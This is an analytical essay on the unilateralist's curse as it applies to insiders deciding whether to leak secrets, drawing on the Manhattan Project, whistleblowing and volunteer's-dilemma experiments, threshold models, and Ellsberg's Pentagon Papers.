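The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a stronger example of this. It employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak, yet most of the public heard of it only after the United States bombed Hiroshima. The project compartmentalized its work, so few employees knew what they were making. *Life* magazine estimated in 1945 that a few dozen people had understood the project's full meaning and perhaps a thousand more had known it involved atoms.

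The harmful leaks came from people who understood the physics. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and committed communist, began passing secrets to the Soviet Union while working in Britain in 1941, and in 1945 he described the plutonium bomb in detail. Theodore Hall, who joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos at 18, approached Soviet agents on his own initiative in 1944, and he and Fuchs did not know about each other.

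Fuchs was serving a side he believed in, so he is closer to a spy than to a leaker of conscience. Hall is harder to classify. He later explained that he had feared what might follow if the United States alone had nuclear weapons. That was a judgement about V\*, and he acted on it without asking any of his well-informed colleagues. Although he gave the secrets to a foreign government, his reasoning was much like a unilateralist's.

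The leak rate implied by these two men also depends heavily on who is counted. Two leakers among about 1,000 knowledgeable people over three years is a rate of about 670 per million person-years. Counting all 130,000 people on the payroll lowers it to about 5 per million, very close to the figure for PRISM. Both rates are crude because they come from a famous failure and leave out other known spies, but the first is surely the better guide to the risk from people who know something worth leaking.

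Any survey of exposed secrets would also have left out Hall's case for half a century. Fuchs confessed in 1950, but Hall never faced charges, and the public learned about him only in the mid-1990s, when the United States released decoded Soviet cables.

### One witness or several

Whistleblowing research mostly finds that people who know about a problem are less likely to speak up when others know too. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) combined a workplace survey with two experiments. The survey covered 132 employees and their managers at a large American electronics company, according to the University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2019). Employees were less willing to raise problems they thought were open secrets. The experiments, with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults, had similar results.

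The effect remained after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe speaking up and thought it would make a difference, so fear and futility don't fully explain it. Hussain and colleagues argue that the effect is especially likely when coworkers have good relationships with managers, presumably because each person can assume that somebody better placed will mention the problem.

The strength of the evidence also seems to matter. In *Reporting Fraud*, an experiment on managers' decisions to report, a sole witness was more likely to report a fraud than one who knew that others were aware of it, but only if the evidence was strong. The study attributed this to witnesses feeling less personally responsible when others also knew. If the same is true of leaks, then unfortunately, sharing a secret with more people would discourage them from exposing blatant wrongdoing more than it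 would discourage a single insider from leaking an ambiguous secret that he or she interprets differently from the rest. But leaking a secret is very different from reporting fraud, so the result may not carry over.

Witnesses may also talk to each other before anyone reports anything. Oc and Kouchaki (2023) propose that the number of colleagues with whom a person raises a moral concern depends on whether the person feels entitled to take up the matter. Such conversations would make insiders' decisions less independent than the leak formula assumes.

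All of this concerns whether an individual witness speaks up, mostly through permitted channels. But a secret comes out if anyone in the group reveals it. If each witness's chance of speaking falls from 50% to 40% when a second witness appears, the chance that at least one speaks still rises from 50% to 64%. For additional witnesses to make a leak less likely, each one's chance of speaking has to fall sharply.

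It did in one experiment. Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, had one player divide a pot of money among several others, only some of whom knew its size and could reveal it to the rest. These informed players had a selfish reason to reveal a small pot, because the uninformed players might otherwise reject a fair offer that looked unfair, but only altruism could explain revealing a large one.

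In an experiment by Choo and colleagues, close to 60% of informed players blew the whistle when nobody else could. When a second informed player could do it instead, the share fell to 20% for the large pot. If two people each have a 20% chance of speaking and act independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 36%, still well below 60%. There was no such drop with the small pot, where self-interest favoured speaking. So adding a second insider may make exposure less likely when the motive is conscience rather than self-interest. However, the experiment tested only one and two insiders. If the rate stayed at 20% each, a group of five would be more likely to produce a whistleblower than a lone insider.

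### Volunteers in larger groups

Economists have tested larger groups with the volunteer's dilemma. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, larger groups are less likely to have even one volunteer. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports a version with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia, each of whom made a single decision. If anyone in the group volunteered, every member received 10 euros, and each volunteer paid either 5 or 8 euros. The table shows how many volunteered, with the equilibrium prediction in brackets.

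| Group size | Volunteers at a cost of 5 euros | Volunteers at a cost of 8 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% (29%) | 20% (11%) |
| 15 | 20% (5%) | 11% (2%) |
| 39 | 23% (2%) | 23% (0.6%) |
| About 100 | 21% (0.7%) | 18% (0.2%) |

The theory predicts volunteering well for groups of three at the lower cost, but badly in almost every other case. The share of people who volunteered stopped falling once groups grew beyond fifteen. In a group of a hundred, about a fifth volunteered, while the theory predicts fewer than one in a hundred.

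The effect on the group was dramatic. Among groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. All sixteen of the larger groups had at least one. For groups of fifteen, the equilibrium predicts a volunteer only 52% of the time at the lower cost and 21% at the higher. (Only four of the sixteen groups had more than fifteen members, but the individual rates leave little doubt about what would happen in others like them.)

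Goeree and colleagues had people play twenty rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Individuals volunteered less as the groups grew, as the theory predicts, but larger groups also failed less often. An older questionnaire study by Axel Franzen, which Kopányi-Peuker summarises, gave each of 203 people between 1 and 100 fellow players. It also found more volunteering than the equilibrium predicts, and volunteering did not decline steadily as groups grew.

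Goeree and colleagues attribute this to a kind of noise. In their account, people usually choose the option that looks better to them but sometimes choose the other, and they also differ in how inclined they are to volunteer. One person's odd choice often makes no difference in a pair, but a group of twelve is quite likely to include somebody who makes one, and one is enough to change the outcome.

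This is close to the mechanism behind the unilateralist's curse, except that here the unusual choice benefits everyone. It's the best experimental reason to expect that secrets known to more people leak more.

The sums are tiny compared with losing a career or going to prison, though. Raising the cost of volunteering from 5 to 8 euros significantly reduced it only in groups of three, which is little guide to how people act when speaking up could ruin their lives. Real insiders can also wait to see whether someone else speaks first. In another experiment that Kopányi-Peuker describes, groups of three had two minutes in which any member could make an investment that benefited all of them. Someone invested in about 84% of groups, but in roughly two-thirds of those it happened only at the last moment. If a secret conceals continuing harm, such a delay could matter as much as whether anyone speaks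 at all.

### Testing the curse itself

None of these experiments tests the unilateralist's curse directly, because their participants know what volunteering is worth. A direct test would give each participant a private, imperfect estimate of an action's value to the group, let any one of them take the action, and vary the number of participants. The experiment could be small because, at V\* = −1, the leak formula predicts that someone will act in 29% of pairs but 82% of groups of ten. A much smaller gap would show that people correct for the curse without being told to.

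The nearest thing to an informal trial is a ritual held on LessWrong every 26 September to commemorate Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false. In 2019 the site's administrators sent 125 users codes that would let any of them take down the front page for the day, and nobody used one. In 2020 they sent codes to 270 users, and one took the page down after someone posing as an administrator tricked him into entering his code.

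Two trials can't establish a trend, even though the larger group failed. The failure does illustrate that a larger group gives a trickster more people to try. That risk doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of V\*, and the failure wasn't an instance of the curse, because the user hadn't concluded that taking the page down would be good.

No one has measured how p changes with N for real secrets when the secret stays the same. Doing so would require a list of secrets that includes the ones that held, a count of the people who understood each one, and a record of leaks that nobody believed or that reached only one recipient. It would also require separating leaks motivated by conscience from those caused by accident, espionage or money. Historians can't assemble such a list for governments, because the secrets that held are still secret. A single organisation could compile one for its own secrets.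 With 5,000 insiders, it should expect about one exposure in fifty years at the PRISM rate and more than one a year at the FBI rate, so a few years of complete records would show which rate was closer.

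## Should an insider who disagrees defer to the others?

An insider who wants to leak a secret that well-informed colleagues are keeping should usually become more reluctant to do so, but how much more depends on why the colleagues are silent. The silence of nine colleagues who felt free to speak is strong evidence against release, but it is little evidence if they were afraid of losing their jobs.

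Bostrom and colleagues call their general advice the principle of conformity. Anyone who acts for the common good and could release a secret alone, or block a release that needs everyone's agreement, should become less likely to act alone. They should become less likely by enough that, if everyone in the same position did the same, the group would not act too often. The principle still allows some leaks, because if no insider ever leaked anything, secrets that ought to come out would stay hidden.

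Insiders can follow the principle in three ways. They can share their reasons and try to agree. Each can correct their own estimate to allow for the curse. Or each can keep their estimate but defer to someone else's decision. Bostrom and colleagues don't think any of these is best in every situation, because the choice depends on how well the insiders can communicate, how sophisticated they are, and what laws and customs already exist.

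Their model gives a rough idea of how much each method could help. Suppose five insiders face many secrets. V\* follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so half the secrets ought to come out. Each insider's error follows the same curve. The table gives the average gain from each way of deciding, as a share of the gain if the insiders knew V\* exactly.

| How the five insiders decide | Share of the possible gain |
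|---|---|
| Each acts on a raw estimate | 53% |
| One insider, picked arbitrarily, decides for all | 71% |
| Each acts only above the best common threshold | 83% |
| They release the secret if most of them favour it | 88% |
| They pool their estimates and act on the average | 91% |

Even the arbitrary choice of one person beats letting all five act freely, although it ignores four of the five opinions.

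### Sharing reasons

Pooling has the best results in the table, but discussing a secret can spread it. If an insider raises the matter with a colleague who turns out not to have access, the insider has already leaked the secret to one person and increased N by one.

Talking can be risky even among people who all have some access. If an organisation splits a secret into parts, as the Manhattan Project did, two colleagues who share what they know may each learn much more of it. An employer could make such conversations safer by telling insiders who else has access, but that list would also help a spy.

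Raising the question also marks an insider as someone who might leak. Those with the strongest doubts therefore have the most reason to keep their doubts private, and if they do, secrecy will look more popular than it is.

Insiders could instead discuss a disguised version of the case, such as whether a company should ever hide a failed safety test. They would learn how their colleagues weigh openness against harm, but not how they judge the actual evidence, and those judgments are the most useful to pool. Even a full discussion may end in disagreement because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, people often still disagree about a project's value after they have all heard the relevant facts.

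### Correcting one's own estimate

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who all know one another's conclusions, can't go on disagreeing. Insiders like this would all reach the same estimate of a leak's value, so there would be no curse. But real insiders start from different assumptions and seldom know what the others have concluded.

An insider can correct for the curse without speaking to anyone, using a method from auctions. Sensible bidders offer less than an item seems to be worth, which economists call bid shading. They estimate what the item is worth assuming that their bid wins, because otherwise the bid makes no difference. Similarly, a leak makes a difference only if nobody else would have leaked, so the insider should estimate what release is worth assuming that no other insider favours it.

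Suppose there are four insiders and one of them estimates the value of release at 1. If secrets are as likely to deserve release as not, and the insider's errors are as large as the real differences between secrets, the best guess is halfway between the estimate and zero, so V\* is probably about 0.5. Release still looks worthwhile. But if the other three estimates are all below 1, the best guess falls to almost exactly zero. An estimate of 1 is therefore the point at which an insider in a group of four should be indifferent. In general, the best common threshold T satisfies

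E(V\* | own estimate = T, all other estimates below T) = 0

where E is the expected value given what follows the bar. Bostrom and colleagues give thresholds of 0.54 for two insiders and 1 for four. The same calculation gives about 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred. In the table, the harmful secret has a V\* of −1 and the beneficial one a V\* of +1.

| Insiders | Best threshold | Harmful secret leaks, threshold of 0 | Harmful secret leaks, best threshold | Beneficial secret stays hidden, threshold of 0 | Beneficial secret stays hidden, best threshold |
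|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 9% | under 0.1% | 6% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 82% | 6% | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 100 | 2.5 | over 99.9% | 2% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

The correction prevents most harmful leaks but also a few beneficial ones. It works better in larger groups if errors follow a bell curve, because an estimate of 2.5 is then strong evidence that release is good. If errors have fat tails, this advantage can disappear, because a very high estimate may be more likely to come from a blunder than from an exceptionally valuable release.

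The thresholds depend on the strong assumptions that the insiders' errors are independent and that every insider knows this. Each insider must also know the distributions of V\* and of the errors, how many insiders there are, and that the rest are using the same threshold. The 2013 working paper says the model could do without some of these assumptions, but would become far more complex. The threshold should be higher in a workplace whose secrets are nearly all justified, and lower in one with a record of hiding abuses.

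If insiders are identical and their common threshold is the best strategy they can share, none of them can improve the expected outcome by departing from it while the others follow it. Armstrong (2012) proved this in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*. His agents agree on how good every outcome is, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and can't communicate.

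The proof relies on the agents being identical, so that a small change by one of n agents has 1/n of the effect of the same change by all of them. If no small change by everyone would improve the expected result, then no small change by one agent would either. No large change by one agent would improve it, because the expected result depends linearly on each agent's strategy. Armstrong doesn't claim that the shared strategy is the best possible arrangement, since giving agents different roles might do better.

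### Leaking only sometimes

The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies similar reasoning to insiders with cruder evidence. Each insider has only a good or a bad impression of publication, and these impressions are right more often than not. An insider with a good impression might reason that publishing makes a difference only if everyone else stays silent, which would mean the others have bad impressions, so it is best to stay silent too.

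But every insider can reason this way and stay silent regardless of their impression. The insider would then learn nothing from the others' silence about what they think, and so should trust the good impression and publish. If everyone does that, silence becomes informative again, and the argument for staying silent applies once more.

The solution is for each insider with a good impression to publish with some probability between zero and one. In the post's example, fifteen insiders have impressions that are 75% accurate and consider wrongful release and wrongful silence equally bad. Each one with a good impression should then publish about 15% of the time.

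A secret that should stay hidden then gets out 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone acts on a good impression. A secret that should come out stays hidden 18% of the time. If both kinds of secret are equally common, the group is wrong about 30% of the time, while a single insider deciding for everyone would be wrong 25% of the time. Adding insiders barely helps, as the two error rates approach 42% and 19%. The post concludes that rational unilateralists are "still rather lousy" and would do far better by majority vote.

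Few insiders would decide at random whether to expose their employer, but differences in courage may have the same effect. If only about 15% of the insiders who favour release dare to act, the group is already cautious enough to correct for the curse. An insider who then becomes even more cautious, out of respect for the principle of conformity, would make release too unlikely. General advice to defer therefore risks overcorrecting, because those most likely to follow it are probably conscientious people who were already hesitating. Armstrong's result offers no firm guidance, because when the best shared strategy involves randomising, one agent can change those probabilities without affecting the expected outcome, although the group would suffer if everybody did so.

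### Do people make the correction?

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this sort of reasoning reliably, and most of the experimental evidence supports them. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. In each experiment, any member could impose an event on the whole group, and all members had the same goal but different information.

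In Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of one of the experiments, a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group must open B if any member chooses it, and otherwise opens A. Each member gets a private hint that points to one box and has a stated chance of being right, between 51% and 100%. With three players, the best rule for everyone to follow is to choose B only if their hint points to B and is at least about 74% likely to be right. With fifty players, that threshold rises to about 97%.

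Lewis and colleagues found that people often imposed an event when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes held back when acting looked right. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. Their dislike of sole responsibility reduced the excess when only a few people could act and knew that the stakes were high. A small team with a grave secret may therefore need less encouragement to defer than a large department with a less serious one.

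People also undervalue others' opinions when they can see them. In five experiments on judging moving dots, *They don’t Know Better than I do* found that many participants preferred to base their final answer on their own look at the dots rather than a summary of a group's answers. This made their answers less accurate. Those who relied on their own look were more confident than the others, but no more accurate.

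Some evidence points the other way. The LessWrong post cites a 2003 study of US federal auctions in which firms corrected very well for the winner's curse, but these firms had plenty of practice, unlike most leakers.

### What the others' silence reveals

So far the insider has only supposed that the others oppose release. An insider who knows that nine colleagues have had the same information for a year without leaking it may have evidence that they do. How much this should change the insider's mind depends on what the colleagues would have done if they had favoured release.

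Suppose the secrecy is initially as likely to be wrong as right. Each insider studies the evidence and gets a signal to "expose" or "keep" the secret. The chance of an "expose" signal is 70% if the secrecy is wrong and 30% if it is right. An insider who gets an "expose" signal should therefore be 70% confident that the secrecy is wrong, which is odds of 7 to 3.

If each of the nine colleagues would certainly have acted on an "expose" signal, their silence means that all nine got a "keep" signal. Each of those signals multiplies the odds by 3/7, so the odds become

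(7/3) × (3/7)^9 = (3/7)^8 ≈ 0.0011

The insider's confidence falls from 70% to about 0.1%.

Now suppose that only 5% of people would dare to act on an "expose" signal. A colleague then stays silent with a probability of 96.5% if the secrecy is wrong (1 − 0.05 × 0.7) and 98.5% if it is right (1 − 0.05 × 0.3). Because these probabilities are so close, nine silent colleagues lower the insider's confidence that the secrecy is wrong only to 66%. If half of people would act on that signal, the same silence lowers the insider's confidence to 17%.

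The insider may not know whether the colleagues are afraid. If it seems equally likely that all of them would act on an "expose" signal or that only 5% would, the chance that exposure is right is 65%. That is much closer to the 66% for a frightened office than to the 0.1% for a fearless one, because the silence is mostly evidence of fear. In a fearless office, complete silence would be surprising even if the secrecy were right, since nine people would all get "keep" signals only 4% of the time. In a frightened office, silence is likely whether or not the secrecy is right.

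In larger groups, silence can lower the insider's confidence considerably even if most colleagues would be too afraid to act. If 5% would dare to act, it takes 42 silent colleagues to bring the insider's confidence below one half, and 99 bring it to 23%. These figures assume that the colleagues judged the evidence separately. If they all relied on the same misleading briefing, the silence of 99 may be little stronger evidence than the silence of one.

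Fear can also reverse the inference. An employer with something to hide may punish dissent more harshly than one with a legitimate secret. Suppose 10% of colleagues would dare to act if the secrecy were right, but only 2% if it were wrong. The silence of nine colleagues then raises the insider's confidence from 70% to 73%.

Fear is common among insiders with access to secrets. *The Public Interest Defense*, a law journal article about the US Espionage Act, observes that the severe consequences of unauthorised disclosure deter many potential whistleblowers. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, describes four NSA whistleblowers who had used only lawful internal channels before Snowden's leak. The FBI harassed them, and the Department of Justice prosecuted one, Thomas Drake. An NSA employee who knew this and stayed quiet wasn't necessarily expressing an opinion about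 surveillance.

An insider can look for indirect signs of what colleagues think. If people complain freely about the company's other decisions but never about this one, they probably don't object to it much. If nobody complains about anything, or if several people who knew the secret have resigned without explanation, colleagues' silence about this decision is weaker evidence that they approve.

### Following existing institutions

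An insider may still think release is right after considering all this. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the insider can keep that opinion but let the group decide, following the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". This approach does not require any calculation.

Almost any rule that gives the decision to one person would remove the curse. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a norm that only the tallest of those able to act may act. But the group would have no protection from that person's errors and biases, and hardly anyone would accept such a rule.

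A more realistic norm is to follow existing institutions, such as laws and customs, if everyone doing so would remove the curse. After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help bioweapons developers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice on whether to publish them. The law didn't require this screening, but if all journals did it, a researcher could no longer get a risky paper published by finding the most permissive editor.

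The 2013 working paper cites the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in support of such norms. On his account, someone has legitimate authority over you if you would act on the right reasons more often by following their instructions than by judging for yourself. This also suggests that deference is a mistake when their instructions are a worse guide than your own judgment. That may be the case with secrets, because the institution that decides whether a secret may come out is often the one that created it, and it may be protecting itself.

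A biased authority can still be better than none. Suppose one official decides alone, with the same random error as any insider, but always undervalues release by a fixed amount. In the model behind the first table, the official does better than five insiders acting on raw estimates unless that bias exceeds about 1.1 standard deviations of the insiders' error. With a hundred insiders, that threshold rises to about 3.1 standard deviations. So the case for deferring to a self-interested institution becomes stronger as more people know the secret. But the comparison overstates the institution's advantage, because it assumes that insiders leak whenever release looks better than silence, and real insiders are more cautious because they could lose their jobs.

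Delmas gives a reason to defer that doesn't depend on whose estimate is better. In a legitimate democracy, citizens have collectively decided who holds which powers, including the power to keep secrets, and an insider who leaks classified information overrides that decision. The duty to respect that decision is strongest in democracies and weak or absent under authoritarian governments. Even in a democracy, Delmas thinks a leak can be justified when the state conceals serious wrongdoing, but the insider should first try lawful channels unless they would be useless.

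When Delmas was writing, the main US laws protecting federal whistleblowers excluded intelligence employees. Her argument is harder to apply to companies because no electorate chose their secrecy rules, although legislatures passed the laws that let companies enforce them.

National institutions can't remove the curse if insiders in several countries know the secret. If insiders in ten countries all follow their own country's law, the country whose law most favours release decides for the rest. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as a new unilateralist situation with nations in place of individuals.

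In his 2016 reply to the paper, Armstrong argues that institutions often manage the curse without anyone reasoning about it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because the later stages of drug development exist partly to catch such dangers. Similarly, a regulator can investigate an insider's concern before anything becomes public, but a leak to the public has no later stage to catch a mistake.

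Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, for poorly regulated areas and for new technologies, because society has had little chance to build protections against them. He notes that future AI belongs to all three. These are also the areas where an insider who wants to defer to an institution is least likely to find a good one.

### Imagining a vote

Where no suitable institution exists, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the insider imagine a vote among everyone able to leak the secret, and leak it only if he or she thinks most would be in favour. Unlike an actual vote, this requires no communication. If everyone predicted the result correctly, the group would do as well as if it had voted.

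But an insider who has only his or her own evidence will predict the result badly. Before learning anything about the nine colleagues, the insider with the "expose" signal is 70% confident that the secrecy is wrong, and so should think that most of them probably got the same signal. The chance that at least six of the ten, including the insider, favour release is 66%, so the norm permits the leak.

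Any other insider with an "expose" signal would reach the same conclusion. If secrecy is right, each of the ten has a 30% chance of getting that signal, and the chance that at least one does is 97%. The result is the same as if nobody had imagined a vote. The norm helps only if insiders have independent knowledge of what their colleagues think. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they say that the norm reduces the curse if the insiders most in favour of exposure realise that they are unusual.

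An insider can learn something about how colleagues would vote from their past behaviour and casual conversation. Their silence is less useful, since an insider who attributes it all to fear can always assume that most of them secretly agree.

It is also unclear who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues worry that a vote among people able to act leaves out those who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was wrong. With secrets, the bias is probably against acting. People who disapprove of a secret project may refuse to join it or resign early, so those who remain are more likely to favour secrecy than equally competent people outside.

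The insider could imagine a vote among everyone the secret affects. Because outsiders don't know the secret, the 2013 working paper suggests imagining that they did, and asking whether most of them would want it released in the real world, where the public doesn't know it. The result could be very different from that of a vote among insiders, as it might have been in Ellsberg's case. But the insider has to invent the opinions of millions of people who have never considered the question, and will find it easy to imagine that they agree.

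### When people differ in values

If insiders agree on the facts but weigh openness against danger differently, there is no error for a higher threshold to correct.

Colleagues who stay silent because of their values provide less evidence about the facts. If half of the nine colleagues would keep any weapon design secret regardless of the evidence, only the other half would have acted on an "expose" signal, and the insider's confidence falls to 17% instead of 0.1%. That is still a large drop, so an insider can't dismiss the others just because some of them have different priorities.

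The insider may still have a reason to defer, but it would have to be about who is entitled to decide. Delmas's argument about democratic power is an example. A majority of insiders has a weaker claim, because access to a secret doesn't entitle people to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

Deference can help a group that is doing harm. The 2013 working paper gives the hypothetical example of mafia bosses who have formed a cartel that any one of them could destroy by withdrawing. If they believed they were serving the common good, they might follow the principle of conformity and stay in, and society would be worse off. Insiders who sincerely believe in a harmful project are in much the same position. Each may see that the others support it and conclude that his or her own doubts are mistaken.

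## When is the lone leaker right?

A lone leaker is most likely to be right when colleagues have kept quiet out of loyalty or fear, and when the leaker has documents showing wrongdoing that outsiders can recognise. The leaker is most likely to be mistaken when the harm from a leak depends on facts the leaker has never seen.

Bostrom and colleagues offer Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as a counterexample to their own principle of conformity. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the papers, he would apparently have had to keep them secret. But the political philosopher Michael Walzer writes in *Just and Unjust Leaks* that most Americans have probably come to believe Ellsberg did the right thing.

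### Who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers?

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, commissioned the Pentagon Papers as a top-secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. More than 36 researchers contributed, according to Top Secret Play, a website about a play based on the case. They came from the Pentagon, the State Department, universities and think tanks. Famous Trials lists Ellsberg among the first recruits.

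The finished study filled 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages, but only 15 copies existed. Three officials donated two of them to RAND, a research centre that did much of its work for the military. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two of the three officials had to agree before anyone could read those copies. Once someone had access, the rule gave nobody a veto over what that person did next.

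Ellsberg kept the study in his office safe at RAND. He says in *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing* that he was authorised to have it. The Defense Supply Agency, which oversaw RAND's security, told the White House that he had held the volumes for 15 months with an old clearance and no need to know what was in them. Williams's *Document of the Month* (2019) reports that the agency also thought RAND officials probably knew what he was doing and let him get away with it. But the agency was trying to show that the leak wasn't its fault.

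Daniel Ellsberg gave the Pentagon Papers to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1969 and later to *The New York Times*, which began publishing them on 13 June 1971. His friend Anthony Russo, who had a security clearance but no access to the papers, helped him copy them. Ellsberg faced twelve felony charges and up to 115 years in prison. The judge dismissed the case after learning that a secret White House unit had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The Pentagon Papers*.

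At least several dozen people knew a good part of the secret, and one of them released it. Nobody asked the others whether they wanted a leak, so Bostrom and colleagues say only that they "presumably" opposed one. Ellsberg writes that dozens of officials, perhaps hundreds, realised in 1964 and 1965 that the government was lying its way into a larger war, and that many were distraught. He thinks none of them even considered taking documents to Congress. A vote on whether the government was deceiving the public might therefore have been much closer than a vote on whether to leak.

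### Three replies to the Ellsberg case

Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember unilateral action mainly when it went well, perhaps because the rare successes were spectacular and the more common failures were forgettable. According to Santa Clara University's *The Ethics of Leaks*, it is just as easy to list leaks that did significant damage as leaks that served the public. But the damaging leaks it describes served narrow interests, so they are weak evidence of how often *conscientious* leakers go wrong. People also tend to overlook leaks that should have happened but didn't, because these usually leave no story to remember.

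Unilateral action could still do good on balance even if most of it fails. If one leak in twenty does 100 units of good and each of the others does 3 units of harm, the twenty together do 43 units of good. A stricter standard for leaking might also still allow the most beneficial leaks. The best threshold for a hundred insiders was about 2.5 standard deviations. Ellsberg might well have been above it, since he believed that secrecy was prolonging a hopeless war that had killed millions of Vietnamese. His case therefore counts against the imagined vote more than against the principle of conformity as a whole.

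Bostrom and colleagues also suggest letting outsiders vote, since many might have wanted the papers released. This gives the right answer for Ellsberg, but someone who has already decided on an answer can usually choose a group of voters who would give it. Outsiders are also badly placed to judge. *Secrets and Leaks*, the CIA's review of political scientist Rahul Sagar's book of the same name, observes that people without inside knowledge could hardly tell whether Edward Snowden's revelations exposed wrongdoing. Delmas notes that polls in 2013 and 2014 found the public divided about Snowden even after newspapers had printed much of what he leaked.

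The result would also depend on what the voters thought they were voting for. Ellsberg says a Harvard professor asked the incoming freshmen in 1974 how many admired what Ellsberg had done, and virtually all of them raised their hands. Very few did when the professor asked how many would hire Ellsberg.

Unilateral action may have benefited humanity because people used to be far too deferential and the curse partly offset that bias. Bostrom and colleagues think this bias has weakened in science, where researchers now win prizes for originality, so the curse may now be more dangerous there.

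It is much less clear that the bias has weakened among people who keep secrets. The Justice Department was still investigating Thomas Tamm in 2009 when he won the Ridenhour Truth-Telling Prize, an American award, for revealing the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. Ellsberg estimates that a leak on the scale of the Pentagon Papers would have been justified every couple of years, but he counts only two in forty years. If he is right, about nine in ten of those justified leaks never happened, though he is not a neutral judge and was writing before Snowden. The law professor Yochai Benkler describes a rise in leaks that challenge systemic practices over roughly the decade ending with Snowden's, though prosecutors were also pursuing leakers aggressively. The reply therefore defends the principle in fields where people act too freely, but gives little reason to apply it where they are already too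 afraid to act.

### Is unilateral action mostly good?

A LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, bases its whole case on this history. It points out that the 2013 working paper admitted the principle of conformity might have required Galileo to obey the Church, and that the 2016 version dropped the example. The post adds Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman as further examples of people who did great good by acting alone.

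The post argues more broadly that many things already hold back unilateral action. People conform by reflex, stay loyal to their friends and fear punishment, and better ways of doing things are hard to discover. A general principle of conformity would add another obstacle. The post accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but claims that the dangers there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. It concludes that people who want to stop an action should explain the specific harm it would do.

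Some commenters replied that technology has made mistakes more dangerous. If one person hadn't invented the machine gun, they said, somebody else soon would have, but a future invention might end human history before anyone could correct the mistake. Another commenter answered that people in every age could have said this about their own time.

One commenter doubted that the insiders who kept the Pentagon Papers secret were all trying to serve the common good, because many of them had taken part in what the papers revealed. Another warned against judging a view by how many people hold it. If 90% of a group take their opinion from the same guru, their agreement counts as only one opinion, and a few dissenters who independently reached the same conclusion as one another may be better evidence.

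The post's heroes are a hand-picked sample, so they can't show that unilateral action is mostly good. Several are also poor examples of the curse. It arises among well-meaning people who estimate an action's value differently, which doesn't describe the people around Schindler and Tubman. Semmelweis urged doctors to wash their hands, which other hospitals could try and then abandon, whereas nobody can take back a published secret. Theodore Hall, who gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union for reasons of conscience, shows that altruists are not always a minor factor in the spread of weapons. But the post's call for specifics is right, since a general warning would apply equally to Hall and Ellsberg.

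### When the majority leans towards secrecy

An imagined vote works well only if insiders are about as likely to overrate release as to underrate it. Ellsberg gives detailed reasons to doubt this. Officials earn access to grave secrets by keeping lesser ones for years, and by then silence is a habit and a source of pride. They promise to keep a secret before they know what it is. Those who break the promise lose their friends as well as their jobs. Ellsberg writes that for at least fifteen years after his trial, all but two or three of his former colleagues avoided being in the same room with him.

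Suppose this makes every insider undervalue release by 1.5 standard deviations of their individual errors. A secret with a V\* of +1 should be released, but the average insider judges release to be worse than silence by 0.5, and only 31% favour it. More than half favour release about 5% of the time in a group of ten, and practically never in a group of a hundred. This is the reverse of the usual result of Condorcet's jury theorem, because adding jurors makes a wrong majority more likely when each juror is more likely to be wrong than right.

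The chance that *at least one* of the ten favours release is still 97.5%. For a harmful secret with a V\* of −1, it is only 6%. Ten unbiased insiders using their best threshold, which is also 1.5, would get the same results. The biased insiders have in effect already made the correction that the principle of conformity requires. If they also defer to the majority, the secret that ought to come out stays hidden 95% of the time instead of 2.5%.

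Nobody has measured the real bias, and insiders can have good reasons for silence. Ellsberg and Aftergood (2013) disagreed by email about how often insiders do. Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, objected that classification decisions are subjective and that people who disagree with a leaker aren't all liars or cowards. He reminded Ellsberg that Ellsberg himself had withheld four volumes of the Pentagon Papers from the press, apparently to avoid disrupting negotiations.

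According to The Dissenter's *The Myth Of Daniel Ellsberg As The 'Good Leaker'*, Ellsberg later gave a different reason for this. He hadn't wanted to give the US government an excuse to break off peace talks, and exposing the names of intelligence sources hadn't troubled him at all. On either account, he thought some of the study should stay secret for the time being.

Many insiders may also have no opinion about a leak because they haven't seen the material, in which case their silence shows neither approval nor fear. Outside the Beltway's *Daniel Ellsberg Wants More Leaks* points out that most people with security clearances see very little secret information, and that almost none see the kind Ellsberg saw.

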